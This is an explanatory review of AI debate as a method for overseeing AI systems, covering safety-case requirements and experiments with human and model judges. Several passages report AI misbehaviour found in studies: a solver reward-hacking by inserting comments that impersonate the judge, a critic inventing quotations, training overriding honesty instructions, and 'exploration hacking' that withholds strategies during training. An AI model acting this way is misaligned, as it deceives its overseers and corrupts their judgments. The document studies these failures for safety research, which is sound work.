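Random slips are less of a problem, because a developer can ask several judges or repeat the question. Zhang and colleagues' protocol for questioning a single model allows for such slips, but its users must estimate how often people make them. Repetition doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to such systematic errors.

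Training may make these errors matter more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses using AI systems to do safety research, argues that optimization concentrates a system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If so, a judge will err more often on a trained model's answers than on ordinary questions. Mistakes by AI systems may also be more alike than those of human researchers, because the systems share weights and training data.

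According to the blog version, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing debate protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that aren't independent. If 30 of the 40 papers analyze the same survey, they provide much less evidence than 30 separate studies would, but a majority vote counts each of them in full. Bob's random checks can catch Alice misreporting a paper, but they can't catch an error in the rule for combining the papers, because that rule is fixed before the debate begins.

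A correct verdict may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that an accurate debater still chooses which true statements to present and how to frame them, and could use those choices to influence what the judge believes about something other than the question in dispute. In their model, each round may convey very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the debater still wins. They propose having the opponent look for persistent discrepancies across rounds, which limits the effect but doesn't eliminate it, and gives the judge more work.

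The economists' advocates were just as free to select evidence, but the council knew what each wanted and could allow for it. An AI debater may have other goals that nobody knows about.

### What a developer would still have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and three colleagues sketched one for AI debate in 2025, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a version of it online. They imagine an AI company that uses a model for its own research. The model works in a sealed data center for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. The company would have to defend four claims:

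1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
3. That fraction doesn't rise once the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to unacceptable harm.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The first also needs evidence that the model hasn't held back during training. A model might avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, such as presenting a good counterargument it is trying to hide, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. They list several ideas for detecting it but no reliable method.

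The third claim relies on continued training, in which the company keeps subjecting the model's answers and actions to debate while the model is in use. This corrects errors only after they have happened, so it makes sense only where a few errors can't do much damage.

That condition is the fourth claim. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions before each reset and at most 1% of them are bad. If sabotaging the research would take 50 bad actions, 10 or so won't be enough. Buhl and colleagues assume that the model uses each error as harmfully as it can, which is suitably cautious. But the calculation fails if errors in one run can build on errors in another, or if a single action could be disastrous. They say the argument doesn't cover such high-stakes uses.

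Even the second claim needs more than a theorem. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires the model's arguments to be stable, and Buhl and colleagues leave blank the space for evidence that they are. The protocol published in October 2026 improves the guarantee but needs the same kind of stability, so that evidence is still missing. Some truths may also be impossible to defend in a debate of this form because people know them only from having seen many examples.

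The second claim also depends on good human judgment, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest requirements to meet. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They also propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. However, judges who do well there may do worse on questions nobody can check. They conclude that the argument as a whole isn't strong with the techniques available in 2025.

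## What have experiments with AI debate found?

The theorems assume a judge who answers small questions correctly. Experiments use real judges, either people or weaker models, and count how often they pick the right answer.

Most of the early experiments used reading tests. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that it beat consultancy in that setting, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win such debates, and the judges became more accurate. Without a hidden text, the results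 were mixed. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier gains came from showing the judge evidence rather than from helping the judge check an answer.

### Human judges

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues tested human judges in debates without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each development. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s merely encouraged research on them, when it actually restricted an existing market.

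Each judge chose a statement and then either read a debate of three short turns per side or questioned a consultant, who might be defending the false statement. The judge then chose again.

| What the judge did | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
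| Questioned a consultant | 51.25% | 48.75% | No |

The improvement after debate is probably real, but it partly reflects a low starting point. Guessing would have been right half the time, so a debate that only made judges doubt their first answer could have raised their accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The two formats also differed less in final accuracy than in how much accuracy changed. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were correct, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and that gap could easily arise by chance.

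The second row tests whether a debate corrects the belief behind a mistake. For example, a judge might read about policy in the 1970s and then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because these judges were about as accurate as those in the first row. But the experiment is too small to settle the question. The judges' accuracy wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the uncertainty in the comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

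Two further results could help developers use such verdicts. Judges who felt surer after a debate were right more often. When the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this meant discarding almost three quarters of the verdicts. Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when small groups voted after reading a debate and confident members' votes counted for more. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

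Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already studied judges with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and had them judge claims such as whether surgical masks block viruses better than homemade cloth ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

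Nearly all of this difference came from judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Skeptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats wasn't significant for them.

The mainstream judges' answers changed as follows:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong and ended right | about 15.5% of sessions | about 15.5% of sessions |
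| Began right and ended wrong | 8.6% of sessions | 22.9% of sessions |

So having an opponent stopped a single adviser from talking these judges out of their correct answers, but it didn't help them correct more mistakes.

A lone consultant could easily mislead people, although it was more persuasive when it was right. Across both groups, a consultant with the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while one with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. Rahman and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, made the consultant defend a false answer about half the time. This is a fair test only if a supervisor has no idea whether the model is honest.

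Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement from debate than Rahman and colleagues did, but their judges started with much lower accuracy. Each of their judges also judged only one debate, so that one debate couldn't affect the next, whereas Rahman's judged several. Both studies give some reason to think that debate can help people who hold mistaken beliefs, but about 30% to 40% of the verdicts after debate were still wrong.

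### When does a critic help an AI judge?

Because models would do most of the judging in training, it matters whether debate helps them too. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of which gained little. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

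One likely reason is that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be confused by it. The researchers tried to remove this advantage by instructing judges to hold a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then became slightly more accurate after debates if its assigned belief was true, and slightly less accurate if it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more, from 50.3% to 60.1% overall. But these judges were also told to answer from their assigned point of view, so it is hard to tell whether a judge that stuck to its belief was unpersuaded or just following instructions.

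Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when an AI judge will benefit. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with definite answers, and let the judge see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic, which was free to agree, commented on it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

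| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked the solution itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
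| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

(The last column covers only verdicts that turned out to be correct. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.)

A critic helped in the first three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated what it wrote as a claim to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarize.

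Only three of the five pairings benefited from debate, even though in all five the debaters were more capable than the judge and the model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so those two conditions aren't enough. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap, so the benefit came from independent criticism and not simply from more computing. Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis because five pairings are too few to establish it, and the three that benefited were also the most capable.

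Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, without making them reject many more correct ones.

### Training against a judge

These experiments test debate as a way of labeling answers, but the 2018 proposal was to train models with it. Training is a harder test because it gives a model many chances to find the judge's mistakes. A model that exploits those mistakes to raise its reward, instead of doing the task better, is *reward hacking*.

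Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and didn't change during training. The training worked like this:

1. The model, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, writes a critique of it.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right.
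4. Alice's reward is the share of those decisions in her favor, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one model without Bob and rewarded another for matching the correct answer.

Without Bob, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by the time training was 30% complete, these appeared in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

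With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice kept her accuracy instead of losing it. At her peak, she solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. Adding the critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to a fallible judge. Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. The stability is more useful, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so won't know when to stop training.

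The debate worked only with a limit on how much Bob could write. In early trials without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favored long texts. The researchers then penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without such a rule, a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge. But the limit can keep Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

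The training reward overrode Bob's instructions to be honest. Those instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, just like a version of Bob instructed to attack. The reward also overrode Alice's instructions when the researchers told her to give wrong answers. She eventually solved the problems anyway, because correct solutions won more often.

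Two other studies from 2026 seem to conflict with this one. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics before a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. Wells's model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess the solutions, so the critic had little useful criticism to learn. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues limited how long the model could reason. This explanation is plausible but untested. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, since Kenton's critic exploited the judge too until the word limit stopped it.

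Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training to avoid its expense. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model judge score every combination. Picking the highest-scoring solution from a group of ten, for example, shows roughly what a model trained to score well with that judge would do. On programming problems, picking solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic largely fixed this. Picking the most damaging critique instead of a random one made no detectable difference.

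That last result suggests that an untrained critic is good enough, whereas Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that a fixed critic did no better than having none. The results probably differ because one study optimized the solver harder than the other. Picking the best of ten solutions can find only tricks the model already uses occasionally. Training can teach it new ones, such as impersonating the judge, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter them. Gould's main experiments also used only 28 problems, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

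### One objection or several turns?

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first comment. In the three pairings where debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Its score didn't measurably change, so the whole benefit came from one independent objection.

This result fits the inquiry conception better than the procedural one. The verdict improved because someone else had examined the solution and written down what was wrong with it. The judge could weigh that objection without hearing the two sides answer each other.

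In the bridge example, though, the council needs to hear the engineer's reply about the age of the load test. Such a reply matters when the objection is misleading and the judge can't see why. Neither condition was common in Elasky's successful pairings, so a rebuttal had little to correct. The critic could agree with the solution and had not been trained with rewards for winning. When it made a mistake, it usually approved a wrong solution rather than inventing a fault in a correct one. The judge also checked objections for itself.

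Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice answer Bob made no difference with the ordinary judge. To create conditions in which a reply should matter more, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now won by making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Alice, when allowed to reply, did so partly by accusing Bob in capital letters. Her replies made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the stronger judge and no reply.

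Gould and colleagues found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. On the proofs, the rebuttal also made the judge much more likely to side with the solver. An extra turn gives a debater another chance to persuade, whether or not they are right, and here it seems to have helped wrong solutions survive fair criticism.

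A single objection is therefore a sensible default when the critic has no reason to mislead and the judge can check the objection. More turns become worthwhile as critics get better at winning and judges find the arguments harder to follow. None of these three studies tested the long debates described in the theorems, where the result depends mostly on the later turns.

### Why a persuasive debater need not be right

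Bob succeeded with long critiques and invented quotations. To study what makes an AI system persuasive to people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

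AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive after the debaters had practiced against it and studied its replies. It normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

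The extra words seem to have been persuasive because they contained more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when limited. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

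An earlier study suggests that rewarding persuasion can reduce accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. One possible explanation is that a model that needs many supporting facts runs out of true ones.

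These were political opinions with no agreed right answer, and nobody was arguing the other side. In a debate, an opponent can point out a false claim, and Rahman's results suggest that this protects judges who start with the right answer. But an opponent can't rebut 37 claims in one short turn, and if both sides write that much, the judge has to decide which of some 70 claims to check. Kenton's word limit on Bob and the speed limit on Hackenburg's AI both address this problem by removing an advantage unrelated to being right.

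Knowing the truth doesn't make a debater persuasive either. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and he learned to do it fairly well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

### Discussion compared with repeated sampling

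A debate uses far more computing than a single answer, so a fair test has to compare it with other methods that use the same amount. Researchers have done this mostly for multi-agent debate, which has no judge. The simplest alternative is to ask one model the question several times and take its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates the problem with results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test:

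| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Five separate answers and a vote | 74.7% |
| Five models that answer, discuss and then vote | 71.5% |

The discussion took extra computing and made the result about three points worse than the vote in the second row, which used the answers the five models had given before they started talking. The result after discussion was still 4.5 points better than a single answer.

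Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reanalyzed nine studies. In 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or an equal budget, discussion scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to score higher 74% of the time. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so these figures don't show how often discussion fails in general, but other recent studies have mostly had similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that discussion beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three tests. Against a vote over nine separate answers, which took about as much computation, it did no better on two of the tests and scored 2.3 points lower on the third. In one comparison from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single model told to work carefully scored 66.7% and produced 619 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while discussion scored 60.7% and used 17,401.

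In some experiments, though, discussion did better. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion had a slight average advantage over voting, with many gains and losses that mostly canceled out. In *RedDebate* (2025), models that discussed their answers gave fewer unsafe responses than a model that used the same number of tokens to criticize itself. For safety, a second point of view may help more than a second attempt, but self-criticism is also easier to beat than voting.

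Voting works because separate attempts often go wrong in different ways, so the mistakes rarely form a majority. Discussion, however, can spread a mistake. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, discuss 250 exam questions. All five agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. Carro and colleagues saw something similar when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus as judges after a debate. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave in more often than a lone judge with the wrong one, but the reverse was true in mixed panels.

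These results are a good reason to prefer voting when a model is honest and usually right, but they are much weaker evidence about AI debate before a judge. A model that has learned to mislead its supervisor may give the same false answer every time. A vote over a hundred samples will then select that answer, and only an opponent who gains by exposing it has a reason to do so.

Discussion should also help when each participant knows something the others don't, like the driver who felt the deck move. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing the evidence for a choice among four candidates between five copies of a model. All five saw facts that favored the wrong candidate, and each also saw some of the facts that favored the right one. A vote over 30 separate answers was correct 1% of the time. Discussion raised this to 18%, which was still worse than guessing, while a single copy that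 saw all the evidence scored 92.5%. Replacing the messages with ones from unrelated questions gave 25%, so discussion may have helped mainly by making the copies less likely to keep their first answers. Only 6% of discussions included every fact that just one copy had seen.
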